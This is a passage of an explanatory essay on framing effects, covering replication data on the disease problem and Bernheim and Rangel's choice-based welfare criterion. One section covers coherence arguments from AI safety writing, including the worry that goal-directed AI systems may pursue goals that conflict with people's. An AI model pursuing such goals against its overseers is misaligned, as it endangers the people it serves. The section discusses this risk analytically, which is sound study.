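Applying the test also takes some judgement about what belongs to an experience. If a shopper enjoys dinner more because they remember that the label said "lean", the label affects the meal, and it will do so even if someone else bought the beef. Bernheim and Rangel think that some cases are uncontroversial, such as an arbitrary number that influences a choice, and that others are less clear. Their method works wherever analysts draw the line and whatever criterion they use. When two analysts reach different conclusions about welfare, it shows whether they disagree because they drew the line differently.

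### Where the tests disagree

The economists Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck, who try to recover preferences from choices that frames have influenced, count a feature as a frame only if it changes what people choose without changing what they prefer.

Maurice stays home when offered a quiet weekend but goes climbing when asked whether he is backing out. He may prefer climbing all along and be distracted by talk of a quiet weekend. Or that question may make staying home worse for him, because he would spend the weekend ashamed. The wording is a frame only in the first case. An analyst has to decide which explanation is true before using his choices to infer his preferences.

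| Test | Staying at home after refusing Rome, or after refusing the mountains | "A quiet weekend" or "backing out" | What the analyst must judge or trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broome | Two options, if the refusal is cowardly | One | Which facts make an outcome better |
| Dreier | Two, if Maurice has the matching imagined preferences | Two, if he prefers one to the other with both in view | What people say about choices they can't face |
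| Tversky and Kahneman | Two, if Maurice denies they are equivalent | One, if he accepts they are equivalent | When someone has reflected enough |
| Bernheim and Rangel | One | One | Which features belong to the experience |
| Goldin and Reck | Doesn't apply, because the alternatives differ | One, if his preference stays the same | Whether the wording changes the preference |

By every test, the beef is one option for a shopper who knows that the two labels describe the same beef, sees no difference worth caring about, and still trades in opposite directions under the two labels. Bernheim and Rangel conclude only that the shopper's choices conflict, and they don't call the shopper irrational.

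The disagreement is about people who think the description matters. Agamemnon and Herb both pass Dreier's test, and Broome's rule goes against both. A defender of Bermúdez would want to accept Agamemnon and reject Herb, and so needs a reason to take a father's horror seriously but not an investor's dislike of a pairing. Bermúdez's requirement that frames not rest on false beliefs doesn't separate them, because Herb need not believe anything false. Drawing the line there seems to require a judgement about values, like the one Broome makes.

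### Coherence and goals in AI agents

Writers on AI safety have encountered the emptiness problem in a different argument. According to this argument, a highly capable AI system will avoid choices that leave it worse off by its own standards, so its preferences will be coherent. It will therefore act as if maximising expected utility and pursue goals that may conflict with human ones.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected to inferring goals from coherence. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that ranks that history above every other. For example, a robot that only twitches maximises its utility perfectly if we assign 1 to its exact sequence of twitches and 0 to every other sequence. The same method made Herb consistent,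 applied to a purchase instead of a whole history. We therefore can't infer anything about what an agent will do from learning that it is coherent in this sense.

A reply to Shah, *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts the argument as technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* makes the weaker claim that coherence arguments push agents towards goals without guaranteeing that they have them. The article also reconstructs the step from goals to danger, in which AI systems that pursue goals very competently will probably be better than people at attaining them, so people face a serious risk to the extent that the systems' goals may not match theirs.

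Coherence regains testable content if we restrict what can count as an outcome. The usual restriction is that an outcome is a state of the world and leaves out the route by which the agent got there. If s(h) is the state in which a history h ends, and u is the agent's utility function, this means:

u(h) = u(h′) whenever s(h) = s(h′)

Suppose an AI agent trades its beef away and back as the shopper did, and ends up 10 cents poorer. If the agent can value whole histories, it may have wanted the round trip. If it values only what it ends up with, and prefers more money to less, it is worse off than if it had done nothing, and an observer can tell that its choices were incoherent.

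The assumption about money is essential, because an agent that is indifferent between all states can do anything without contradicting itself. The twitching robot could be such an agent. The restriction still stops us from saying that the robot wants one exact sequence of twitches when another sequence would leave the world in the same state.

Treating two options as the same whenever they lead to the same result assumes that the agent cares only about results, and coherence doesn't justify that assumption. People often care about how they get a result too, and may prefer earning money to stealing the same sum, even if nobody would ever find out. An AI system trained to avoid dishonest methods might also care how it reaches a result. But if developers reward a system only for results and penalise wasted steps, there is some reason to expect that it will care mainly about results, and that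 taking a wasteful route back to where it started is a mistake.

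## What experiments on people show about the cause

Even with an agreed rule for counting options, we can't tell whether people in framing experiments are making a mistake unless we know why their choices change. The explanations covered so far are prospect theory, inference from the speaker's words, and valuing an outcome under a description. There is also a purely linguistic one, in which people understand "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 people will be saved". Each explanation predicts something different when an experimenter alters the set-up:

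| Why choices change | One person sees both wordings | The numbers are clearly exact | People know the wording is random | People are experts or must give reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory | Effect shrinks if they notice the equivalence | Effect stays | Effect stays | Effect shrinks only if they rework the problem |
| Inference from the speaker's words | Effect shrinks, because the hints cancel | Effect stays | Effect disappears | Effect shrinks for people who know what is typical |
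| "At least" reading | Effect stays, because the sentences differ in meaning | Effect disappears | Effect stays | Effect can stay, since careful readers may read this way |
| Valuing under a description | Effect stays if the values really conflict | Effect stays | Effect stays | Effect stays, and people can defend both answers |

Experiments by Leong and by Ghasemi and colleagues tested wording chosen at random, and the framing effect mostly persisted. This is evidence against the view that people's inferences from the speaker's words fully explain the effect, unless people draw those inferences out of habit.

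### How big the effect is

The 50-point gap in the original disease problem was larger than most later ones. Researchers often compare experiments using d, the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation. The 1981 percentages convert to a d of about 1.2. Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis of 136 papers found an average d of 0.31 for risky choices, though many of those papers used altered versions of the task. Steiger and Kühberger (2018) reanalysed the same data, correcting for journals' preference for significant results, and got 0.52. Such corrections usually lower an estimate. This one uses only the significant results, so it leaves out many versions of the task in which the effect was weak, which may be why the estimate rose.

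The Many Labs project was a better test of reliability because its laboratories all followed one protocol. According to BITSS's *A replication example*, 36 laboratories in 11 countries repeated tests of 13 published effects, including gain-loss framing. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014) reports that ten replicated consistently. Framing was one of them, with an effect size (d) of about 0.6, half the original. Otterbring and colleagues (2021) later repeated Tversky and Kahneman's problem with real and hypothetical diseases and found the framing effect with both.

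The newest large replication had a similar result. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, analysed the choices of 1,697 American adults who roughly matched the census on gender, race, region and income but were more educated than average. They chose between a sure option and a gamble in four scenarios, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. With the standard wording, people chose the gamble 23.8% of the time when the options were described as gains and 47.5% of the time when they were described as losses, a gap that also converts to a d of about 0.6. The frame therefore affects choices, but more people ignore it than follow it.

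### "Exactly" and "at least"

Numbers in ordinary speech are often minimums. Someone who says you need 200 points to pass doesn't mean that you fail with 201. David Mandel (2014) argued that people understand the numbers in the disease problem this way. If at least 200 people will be saved, between 200 and 600 will live. If at least 400 will die, between none and 200 will live. A reader who thinks every number in each range equally likely would expect 400 survivors under the first wording and 100 under the second, while the gamble saves 200 on average under both. It would then be sensible to choose the sure programme under the first wording and the gamble under the second.

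Mandel tested this by adding the word "exactly" before the numbers 200 and 400 in the options. With the original wording, 58% of participants chose the sure option when it was described as saving 200 people, and 26% chose it when it was described as 400 people dying. With "exactly" added, the figures were 59% and 43%, so the gap halved from 32 points to 16. But with about 38 people per group, the 16-point gap has a margin of error of about 22 points either way, so the result is consistent with both no effect and an effect as large as the original. The reduction was not statistically significant either.

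Two other findings supported Mandel's explanation. The effect was stronger when the options included the words "at least". When he asked people how they had understood the numbers, 64% said they had read them as "at least" that many, and only this group showed the usual framing effect.

The psychologists Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson repeated Mandel's procedure with about 98 people per group. In *Exactly* (2013), a post on their blog Data Colada, they reported a strong framing effect with "exactly" in the wording (p < 0.001). They also reported results from their colleague Uri Simonsohn, who runs the problem with "exactly" in his class every year. Over two years and 250 students, 63% chose the sure option when it was described as saving 200 people, and 25% chose it when it was described as letting 400 die. Mandel welcomed the replication but disagreed with parts of it in a response now archived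 as *Framing effects, replications, and scientific inference* (2013).

In two experiments, Chick, Reyna and Corbin (2016) used instructions, worked examples and quizzes to teach participants that the unmentioned people meet the opposite fate, so that saving 200 of 600 means that 400 die. People who had learned this still showed a robust framing effect. Chick and colleagues accepted that words like "at least" can change how people understand the options, but concluded that the effect can occur without this ambiguity.

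*Numeral Modification and Framing Effects* (Claus and Walch, 2024) reports another experiment with "exactly", in which the same 52 German-speaking students saw both wordings of a disease problem set in a war zone, with word puzzles in between. Of these students, 51.9% took the sure option when exactly 200 people would be saved, and 34.6% when exactly 400 would die. The students also decided whether to fund a research team. The request was approved by 92.3% when exactly 30 of the team's 50 projects had succeeded, and by 65.4% when exactly 20 had failed.

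Claus and Walch also raise a problem with Mandel's survey. He asked people right after they chose how they had read the numbers, so some may have picked the reading that justified their choice. In an earlier experiment, Claus put other tasks between the choice and the question, and 79% of participants said they had read the numbers as exact. Both these participants and the rest showed the framing effect.

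The "at least" explanation has the most trouble accounting for results with "at most" and "up to", which both set a maximum. If readers cared only about the range of possible outcomes, both phrases should reverse the usual effect, because at most 200 survivors is a worse prospect than at most 400 deaths. Claus and Walch tested this with 101 students. "At most" did reverse the effect, but "up to" produced the usual one. Their explanation is that "at most 200 people will be saved" draws attention to the people who won't be, while "up to 200" doesn't.

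Mandel's "at least" reading may still be reasonable for the people who adopt it. In *When Half Is at Least 50%*, Mandel and Kelly (2024) ran three experiments, with 902, 431 and 755 people. Participants read a forecast about a group of 1,000, such as "it is likely that half of these civilians will survive", and estimated the exact number of survivors. Someone who takes "half" to mean at least half should give a number above 500. If the forecast is that half will probably die, the number should be below 500. Both predictions reverse when the forecast calls the outcome unlikely. The estimates followed this pattern in all three experiments. People who answered this way were no less coherent on other questions, and in two of the experiments they were better with numbers.

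People tend to interpret a forecast about "half" loosely because nobody expects an analyst to predict exactly 500 deaths, whereas the disease problem gives a scientist's exact estimate. Some people probably do read its numbers as minimums, and for them that reading must add to the effect. Estimates of how many people do this range from about a fifth to nearly two-thirds. Sorting people by the reading they report won't settle the question, since they may choose first and then report a reading that fits their choice.

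### The half that the wording leaves out

"Exactly 200 people will be saved" fixes the number but does not state what happens to the other 400. As *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* points out, only the sure option leaves out half its outcome, because the gamble gives both of its possible results. DeKay varied whether the sure option mentioned its good half, its bad half or both, and did the same for the gamble, in gain wording and in loss wording. Each participant saw only one of the 18 combinations, in all four scenarios. Some of the results follow, with DeKay's wording shortened and the numbers converted to the familiar 600 lives.

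| Sure option | Gamble | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 200 saved | Both possible results | 23.8% |
| 400 die | Both possible results | 47.5% |
| 200 saved, 400 not saved | Both possible results | 25.0% |
| 200 do not die, 400 die | Both possible results | 34.9% |
| 200 saved | 2/3 chance that none are saved | 11.3% |
| 400 not saved | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved | 62.0% |
| 200 do not die | 2/3 chance that 600 die | 20.7% |
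| 400 die | 1/3 chance that none die | 82.3% |

In the last four rows, the experimenter mentions only the good half of one option and only the bad half of the other. When the wording is always about people being "saved", changing which halves appear moves the share choosing the gamble from 11% to 62%. That shift is twice the standard framing effect, and a switch between "saved" and "die" can't explain it. Such lopsided descriptions also sound like advice. A doctor who told you that one treatment saves 200 people, and that the other has a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, would clearly be recommending the first. Sher and McKenzie's account has difficulty explaining the original problem because one frame covers both programmes, but that difficulty doesn't arise here.

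Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd's fuzzy-trace theory offers another explanation, that people reduce the numbers to a rough meaning, or gist. The sure programme saves some people, while the gamble saves some or none, so the sure programme seems better. When the wording is about deaths, some people die under the sure programme and some or none die under the gamble, so the gamble seems better. The theory predicts that the effect will vanish if the experimenter deletes the part of the gamble in which nobody is saved or nobody dies, because there is then no "none" to compare. DeKay's results fit this prediction. The gamble attracted 36.7% in the gain wording and 29.6% in the loss wording, a slight difference in the opposite direction from the usual effect. Earlier experiments had found the same, including the replication by Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Risky choice framing with various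 problem descriptions*.

When both options are fully described, the two comparisons cancel, so fuzzy-trace theory predicts no effect. The "at least" reading also predicts none, because a full description leaves nothing open. Earlier studies had found no effect, but DeKay found a gap of 10 percentage points with 477 people making four choices each. The gap appeared whether the sure option or the gamble came first. The earlier studies typically had fewer than 100 people for this comparison. If the true gap is 10 percentage points, an experiment with 50 people per group and one choice each would detect it only about one time in five.

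DeKay argues that the remaining gap arises because "400 people will not be saved" sounds milder than "no people will be saved", although both mention people who aren't saved. On a scale where "200 saved" counts as +1 and "none saved" as −1, the data fit best if "400 not saved" counts as −0.23. The full description of the sure option then averages about +0.39 in the gain wording and, by the same reasoning, −0.39 in the loss wording, while the gamble averages 0 in both. People should therefore lean slightly towards the sure option in the gain wording and towards the gamble in the loss wording. DeKay chose the −0.23 to fit the data, so the fit is weak evidence by itself, but the same value also predicted choices well in two earlier samples.

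Loss wording can change how people feel even when there is no gamble. *In COVID-19 health messaging, loss framing increases anxiety* (2022) reports on 15,929 people in 84 countries, who felt more anxious after reading that they could endanger themselves and others than after reading that they could protect themselves and others. The messages weren't two descriptions of the same choice, though, so this result doesn't show whether anxiety causes the reversals.

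### When the same person meets both wordings

Most of these experiments gave each person one wording. A person who sees both can notice that they are equivalent and correct themselves. Kahneman and Tversky's participants didn't, even when they saw the two versions only minutes apart. The effect also persisted over a much longer series in a laboratory study in Bremen, *Individual differences moderate effects in an Unusual Disease paradigm*, in which 55 undergraduates each made 384 test choices while the wording, the odds and the number of people at risk kept changing. In the analysis, which left out 12 students who often failed attention checks, participants took the gamble in 60.1% of loss trials and 39.9% of gain trials. These students must have known that both kinds of wording existed, but with so many changing numbers, few would have spotted that a particular trial repeated an earlier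 one.

Reyna, Roue and colleagues (2025), in *High in Numeracy, High in Reflection, but Still Irrationally Biased*, gave 648 students and 259 certified accountants one gain problem and one loss problem, one about a disease and the other about a business. The instructions stressed that every number was exact. Of the accountants, 49% chose the sure option twice or the gamble twice, as did 42% of the students. Among those who switched, 113 accountants and 301 students took the sure option for gains and the gamble for losses, while 20 accountants and 75 students did the reverse. Random switching would have produced about equal numbers in each direction, so the frame must have determined the choices of at least a third of each group.

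These numbers don't come from people taking more risks with a company's money than with lives, which could be reasonable, because half of the participants saw the disease as the gain problem and half saw it as the loss problem. But the design was meant to hide the equivalence, so the participants never had to face a contradiction.

Bernstein, Chapman and Elstein (1999) showed people both wordings of medical choices side by side and found that this counteracted the framing effect. One explanation is that framing effects are errors, and participants saw their mistake. But Sher and McKenzie would also predict this result, since a listener who hears both wordings gets two hints that point in opposite directions. Hospitals can therefore use joint presentation to counteract the effect, but the result doesn't establish what causes it.

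### Experts, reasons and debate

In a study by Reyna and colleagues, accountants showed about as large a framing effect as students, which suggests that framing effects don't come from carelessness or poor arithmetic. The accountants had 11 years of experience on average. When outcomes were described as gains, 42.4% of them chose the gamble, compared with 78.3% when outcomes were described as losses, a gap of 36 percentage points. Among students, the figures were 29.6% and 64.5%, a gap of 35 points. The accountants did no better than the students even on the business problem.

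Participants also took a three-question test of whether they check their first, intuitive answer. In one question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but the intuitive answer is 10. The framing gap was 19 points among students who got no question right and 44 among those who got all three right. The accountants' results had no clear trend. Reyna and colleagues think the test-takers who do well rely on gist because they are advanced reasoners, but still call the result irrational. The result also fits an explanation in which responding to frames is reasonable, since Holmes and colleagues found that people who responded to a frame were slightly better at inferring what a writer believed. Under either explanation, more careful thinking doesn't remove the effect when a person sees only one wording.

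LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003) examined claims that thinking more, or having to justify a choice, protects people from framing. People who enjoy thinking hard were as easily swayed as others when each person saw only one wording. They were more consistent than others only when they saw both wordings and could notice that their choice should not depend on the wording.

Druckman (2004) tested framing effects under conditions closer to politics, where people rarely hear only one wording for long. Some participants read the problem in competing wordings, and others discussed it in groups, some of which mixed people who had read different versions. Competition and mixed discussion limited the framing effect and often eliminated it. This suggests that voters in a contested election are less susceptible to framing than a patient who hears from only one doctor. Like joint presentation, however, the design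 can't show whether framing effects come from error or from missing information, because an opponent's wording both exposes an error and supplies the missing information.

### Which effects look like errors

The case that framing effects are errors is strongest for the paired gambles and the roulette wheels, where respondents had all the numbers and still chose the worse option. The effect of labeling a single thing, such as the research team's record, looks more like inference from the wording, though the labels still affect people who know that a computer chose them.

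The framing effect in the disease problem seems to have more than one cause. In DeKay's data the gap falls from 24 points to 10 when people read full descriptions, so more than half of it depends on what the standard wording leaves out. Readers may take the incomplete descriptions to mean "at least", reduce them to a gist, or treat them as hints, and these explanations are hard to tell apart. DeKay notes that the simplest version of the "at least" account makes the same predictions in all 18 combinations as a scoring rule from his earlier work with a colleague, which rates each description only by whether it mentions the good half, the bad half or both. The wording of the gamble mattered nearly twice as much as the wording of the sure option, which counts against the "at least" reading because Mandel had found that people read gambles as minimums less often than sure options.

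None of the experiments described here identifies the source of the remaining 10 points. Even a complete description reflects someone's choice of words, and "400 die" may still suggest something that "400 not saved" doesn't. A cleaner experiment would give people full descriptions, tell them that a coin toss had decided the wording, and then let them revise their answers with both versions in front of them. If the gap closed after they learned of the coin toss, they had been drawing inferences from the speaker's choice of words. If it closed only after they saw both versions, they had been making a mistake that they could recognise. Some people might still keep both answers, and the experimenter would then have to ask whether they endorsed them. Someone who endorsed both, and could say what each wording rightly brought to mind, would be an ordinary example of what Bermúdez sees in Agamemnon.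 Someone who kept both but wished they could drop one would be more like a person who has measured the lines in an optical illusion and still sees them as unequal.

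## Welfare from choices that no frame reverses

The health ministry in the disease problem has to fund a programme, whatever makes people reverse their choices. Under ordinary welfare economics, it judges the programmes by what people choose. If they take the sure programme when they could have had the gamble, they are better off with the sure programme, and the ministry can conclude this without a theory of the good life. Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, lists the premises behind this rule: people are the best judges of their own well-being, stable and coherent preferences govern their judgements, and those preferences guide their choices. Someone whose choice changes with the wording doesn't fit these premises. The rule then ranks each programme above the other, so the ministry can't use it to decide which one to fund.

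An economist could look for the preference behind the choices by modelling how the wording distorts them. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, objects that several models usually fit the same choices but have different implications for welfare. For example, two economists may predict exactly the same choices for someone who always gives extra weight to today's pleasures. One may think this person wants to be patient but keeps giving in to temptation, while the other may think they want to live in the moment but worry too much about the future.

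Bernheim and Rangel judge welfare without assuming a hidden preference. They keep the rule that the chosen option is better, but apply it only where a person's choices agree across frames. Where the choices conflict, they leave the options unranked.

### Unambiguous choice

Bernheim and Rangel write a choice situation as (X, d), where X is the set of options and d is the frame, and use their delegation test to decide what belongs in d. The analyst then picks a welfare-relevant domain, the set of situations that count as evidence of what is good for the person. This domain may include every situation or leave out those in which the person was confused.

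An option x is unambiguously chosen over y, written x P* y, if the person never chooses y when x is also available. This must hold for every frame and every set of options in the domain that includes both. If someone takes x whenever x and y are the only options, but takes y when a third is added, x and y are unranked.

To see how this works, add a weak programme to the disease problem, one that saves 50 people for certain. Under the illustrative value function used earlier for prospect theory, the weak programme is worth about 7.1 when the wording is about lives saved and −46.9 when it is about deaths. It comes last under both wordings, while the other two programmes swap places as before. The person therefore chooses as follows:

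| Options on offer | Lives-saved wording | Deaths wording |
|---|---|---|
| Sure, gamble | Sure | Gamble |
| Sure, weak | Sure | Sure |
| Gamble, weak | Gamble | Gamble |
| Sure, gamble, weak | Sure | Gamble |

The person never takes the weak programme when either of the others is available, so both are unambiguously chosen over it. The sure programme and the gamble are unranked. Bernheim and Rangel call an option a welfare optimum if the person doesn't unambiguously choose any other available option over it, so the sure programme and the gamble are both optima. The ministry can rule out the weak programme without knowing why the wording matters or which wording to trust, but it still has no guidance on its original choice between the other two.

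Some economists treat a person with conflicting choices as several selves, and count a change as an improvement only if every self prefers it. In the example, one self ranks the programmes sure, gamble, weak and the other ranks them gamble, sure, weak. They agree only that the weak programme is worst, which is also the result under P*. Bernheim and Rangel prove that the two methods always agree if every frame can occur with every set of options and the person follows a single ranking within each frame. If every self prefers x to y, no self chooses y when x is available. Conversely, if the person never chooses y when x is available, every self must choose x when offered only the two, and so prefers x to y. An analyst can therefore use agreement among selves as a shortcut without assuming that the person really has several selves.

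### Why the ranking never runs in a circle

A ranking that ran in a circle would be useless to the ministry, since every programme would be worse than some other. P* can't do this, however erratic the person is. Suppose there were a cycle:

x₁ P* x₂, x₂ P* x₃, …, xₙ P* x₁

Suppose there were a cycle of options x₁, x₂, …, xₙ in which the person never chooses an option when the one before it is available, and never chooses x₁ when xₙ is available. If they were offered all n options at once, they couldn't choose any one of them, because an option that rules it out would also be available. But they must choose something, so there is no such cycle.

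The proof works only if the domain includes a choice from all n options. Bernheim and Rangel therefore assume that, for every finite set of options, the domain includes at least one situation in which the person chooses from that set. They also assume that the person always chooses something.

Broome's Maurice shows why this matters. He prefers home to Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to home. If an analyst knows only these three choices, P* is cyclic. Now suppose that Maurice picks Rome when all three are on offer. Rome is still unambiguously chosen over mountaineering, and mountaineering over home, but home and Rome are now unranked because he took Rome when he could have stayed at home. P* is therefore no longer cyclic. Salant and Rubinstein define a similar relation based only on choices between two options. It can rank more options than P*, but it is still cyclic for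 Maurice.

P* also ranks as many pairs of options as any criterion can without overruling the person. A criterion overrules the person if it ranks another available option above one they chose. Suppose a criterion ranks x above y and P* doesn't. Then in some situation in the domain the person chose y when x was available, so the criterion overrules that choice. A criterion that never overrules the person therefore ranks x above y only if P* does.

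Bernheim's 2016 article restates the case for P* as three requirements. A welfare ranking should contain no cycles, include every unambiguous choice, and never place another option in a set above one that the person chose from that set. Only P* meets all three, because the second requires every ranking in P* and the third rules out any others.

An option can be a welfare optimum in a set even if the person never chooses it from that set. In an example that Bernheim and Rangel base loosely on an experiment with jam, a shopper buys strawberry whenever there is only one other flavour, but buys nothing when there are thirty. Buying nothing may be best for the shopper facing thirty jars, since that is what they choose. Strawberry may be best too, since they choose it over each of the other flavours when the decision is easier, and P* doesn't rank either option above the other.

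### Anchors and amounts

The same method gives a range for what something is worth. If the lowest price someone will accept for an object varies from $3 to $5 depending on the frame, Bernheim concludes that owning it is worth at least $3 and at most $5 to them.

Bernheim and Rangel apply this to anchors. Suppose a shopper divides a budget between wine, z, and everything else, y, and an anchor d affects how much the wine seems to matter. Under a given anchor, the shopper maximises

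u(y) + d·v(z)

where u and v are the values of the two kinds of spending. If u and v are both logarithms, the shopper spends the fraction d ÷ (1 + d) of the budget on wine. With $60 to spend and anchors that move d between 0.5 and 2, spending on wine varies from $20 to $40. Every amount in that range is a welfare optimum, because some anchor leads the shopper to choose it. No amount outside the range is. Spending $10 on wine, for example, is worse than spending $20 under every anchor.

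If weaker anchors move d only between 0.8 and 1.25, the range narrows to between $26.67 and $33.33. If the anchors have no effect, d is always 1 and the only optimum is $30, as in standard welfare analysis. Bernheim and Rangel prove more generally that the welfare optima approach the standard ones as a person's choices approach those of a consistent chooser. Standard analysis is therefore roughly right when framing effects are small.

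However, the method can't show that one frame in the domain is better for people than another. A shopper who spends $25 on wine under one anchor and $35 under another has the same budget both times, so neither result is unambiguously worse. For the same reason, the ministry can't use P* to decide which wording to print unless it has grounds for disregarding one of them.

### When the observer can't see the frame

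So far the analyst has known which frame the person faced. Salant and Rubinstein consider an observer who knows that frames matter but can't see them. For each set A, this observer has only a list of the options the person has ever chosen from A. Any collection of such lists could come from someone whose choices depend on frames, so the observer can't rule anything out without further assumptions.

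Salant and Rubinstein prove that the lists look as if they came from a single ranking when two conditions hold. The first is that the person follows some ranking in each frame. The second is that if they take x from A in one frame and from B in another, there is a frame in which they take x from A and B combined. This single ranking may be incomplete, and each list contains exactly the options that nothing else on offer beats.

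The disease example meets both conditions. An observer who didn't know the wording would see someone who always rejects the weak programme and sometimes takes the sure programme, sometimes the gamble, as if those two were unranked. The person who takes the best option in a good mood and the worst in a bad one fails the second condition, because they sometimes take the middle option from a pair but never from all three.

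Even when a single ranking fits, it may not be the person's preference. In Salant and Rubinstein's example of limited attention, the frame is a number n, the number of options that the person has time to consider. The person notices options in a fixed order, looks at the first n and takes the best of those. Suppose a shopper notices laptops in the order Ace, Bolt, Core, but would rank them Bolt, Ace, Core after looking at all of them:

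| Laptops on offer | Looks at one | Looks at two or more |
|---|---|---|
| Ace, Bolt | Ace | Bolt |
| Ace, Core | Ace | Ace |
| Bolt, Core | Bolt | Bolt |
| Ace, Bolt, Core | Ace | Bolt |

The pattern is the same as in the disease problem, with Ace as the sure programme, Bolt as the gamble and Core as the weak programme. P* puts Core last and leaves Ace and Bolt unranked. But the shopper prefers Bolt, and buys Ace only when they haven't looked at Bolt. Salant and Rubinstein point out that the ranking that fits these choices treats the order of attention and the order of preference in the same way.

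An observer who can see n can infer more. When n is 1, choices from pairs reveal which laptop the shopper notices first, and when n is 2, they reveal which one the shopper likes more. But the observer must also know that n measures attention. If n were only a label for two wordings, the choices would not show that the second column is a better guide to welfare than the first.

Bernheim answers a similar complaint by Rubinstein and Salant about choices from lists. He says that if there is evidence, such as eye-tracking data, that people don't look at everything on a list, the analyst should leave hurried choices out of the domain before working out P*. This deals with the laptops, but it relies on evidence about attention where the method was supposed to rely on choices.

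### Choices that agree and may still be wrong

Salant and Rubinstein also call it a strong assumption that choices reveal well-being, even when a single ranking fits the choices. Dalton and Ghosal (2011), in *Decisions with Endogenous Frames*, describe how the assumption can fail. Their frames include aspirations and habits, and can result from what people do. In one version of their model, a person's action determines the frame they end up in, but the person treats the current frame as fixed.

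Suppose someone chooses between a plain car and a luxury car, and their satisfaction depends on what they are used to:

| | Used to a plain car | Used to a luxury car |
|---|---|---|
| Drives the plain car | 6 | 2 |
| Drives the luxury car | 8 | 4 |

If a person chooses the luxury car over the plain one whichever they are used to, P* ranks the luxury car higher. But people get used to what they drive, and after a while the plain car's owner has a satisfaction of 6 and the luxury car's owner has 4. Dalton and Ghosal count a person as rational only if they take this into account, and someone who did would buy the plain car. They conclude that frames matter for welfare, and that policy should help people anticipate how their actions will change their frames.

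Dalton and Ghosal's conclusion requires comparing a satisfaction of 6 in one frame with 4 in another, and they openly assume that such comparisons make sense. Bernheim and Rangel could reply that a buyer who doesn't expect to get used to the car has misunderstood the options, and that the analyst should look at what buyers choose once they understand that they will get used to it. That reply requires evidence of the misunderstanding, and it excludes most real car purchases from the domain.

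### What one odd frame can do

P* also has the opposite weakness, because a single strange situation can leave two options unranked even when one is plainly better. Adding situations to the domain can only add counterexamples, so P* may rank fewer options but never more.

Bernheim's example concerns someone who gives full weight to today and less to every later day. Suppose all later days get half weight and enjoyment is proportional to money. On Monday, this person can choose to receive $100 or $80 on Wednesday. If they choose the $100, they can swap it on Tuesday for $60 paid that day. On Tuesday the $60 would count in full and the $100 as $50, so they would swap. They foresee this on Monday, when the $60 counts as $30 and the $80 as $40, so they choose the $80.

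The person has now taken $80 when $100 on the same day was available, so P* no longer ranks the larger sum above the smaller one. The same method works for any larger Wednesday sum below $160, because the swap must be worth more than half of that sum to tempt the person on Tuesday and less than $80 to deter them on Monday. Bernheim notes that anyone who finds this result uncomfortable is implicitly judging that the staged choice shouldn't count.

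If nothing is left out of the domain, Bernheim and Rangel prove that a competitive market is also efficient under P* almost regardless of how consumers choose. Efficient here means that no feasible alternative would give every consumer something they unambiguously choose over what they have. If there were such an alternative, each consumer's share of it would have to cost more than they could spend, since otherwise they wouldn't have chosen what they did. The whole alternative would then be worth more at market prices than what firms actually make, and profit-maximising firms would have made it instead. The theorem applies even if misleading labels and arbitrary anchors influence every purchase, so it is little evidence that shoppers are well served.

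### Which choices to leave out

An analyst who wants P* to rank more options has to remove some choices from the domain, and most of the argument about a person's welfare is then about which ones. Bernheim and Rangel's main ground for removing a choice is that the person misperceived the options. In one of their examples, someone chooses x when a speaker describes the options, and y when part of the description is in writing. If the room was dark, we should trust the choice of x. They make a similar argument about addiction, citing evidence that after repeated drug use, things associated with the drug make the brain's system for predicting rewards malfunction. Choices made around those cues therefore rest on bad information, and choices made in advance are a better guide.

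This ground requires evidence about the chooser's mental processes, but no opinion about whether x is better than y or whether drugs are bad for people. Bernheim and Rangel accept such evidence to decide which choices count, though never as a replacement for choices.

Bernheim and Rangel also consider coherence, which means keeping groups of choices that fit together and dropping isolated anomalies. For the person with the Wednesday payments, this would remove choices made in stages and keep those that settle everything at once. The $100 then ranks above the $80 again. For an ordinary problem of spreading spending over time, the only welfare optimum is the plan that looks best on the first day. This is because later choices can't change what the person has already spent, so only first-day choices can compare plans that differ in first-day spending. Coherence is difficult to use as a general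 test because any single choice is coherent by itself, and Bernheim and Rangel have no general rule for how large a group has to be.

Their other candidates do worse:

- **Simplicity.** An analyst could keep only choices between two options, which are easier to understand. But Maurice's choices between pairs go round in a circle.
- **Frequency.** An analyst could follow what the person usually chooses. But there are many ways to count frames, and a rare frame may be the one that explains the options properly.
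- **The person's own verdict.** An analyst could ask people which frame they would rather choose in. But the diner who orders fruit on Thursday and cake on Friday has to give this verdict before Friday's temptation arrives, so it is bound to resemble Thursday's choice. More generally, the verdict is one more choice in one more frame, and nothing in the choices themselves gives it a higher rank.

For some people, such as those with severe dementia, nearly every choice may be suspect. Bernheim and Rangel would then use the choices of similar people whose judgement is sound, and they accept that this is paternalism.

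### Bernheim's later version

Bernheim has since changed his reasons for relying on choice. In 2008 he defended it partly because choices are a fair guide to well-being, and partly because it may be good in itself for people to have what they would choose. In 2016 he based it on people's judgements. He distinguishes direct judgements, about things people care about for their own sake, from indirect ones, about the means of getting them. Suppose Norma chooses a yellow box because she remembers that it contains bananas, but it contains pears. Her mistake is in her indirect judgement about the box, not her direct judgement about fruit. Bernheim argues that behavioural economics has found many faults in indirect judgements and none in direct ones, so analysts should defer to direct judgements and to indirect ones that are correctly informed.

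He also denies that people have pre-existing "true preferences" that their choices reveal. In his view, people weigh the many aspects of an experience only when they have to choose or answer a question, and the weights can depend on the context. Two conflicting choices may then both be sound, so an analyst shouldn't assume that one of them is a mistake.

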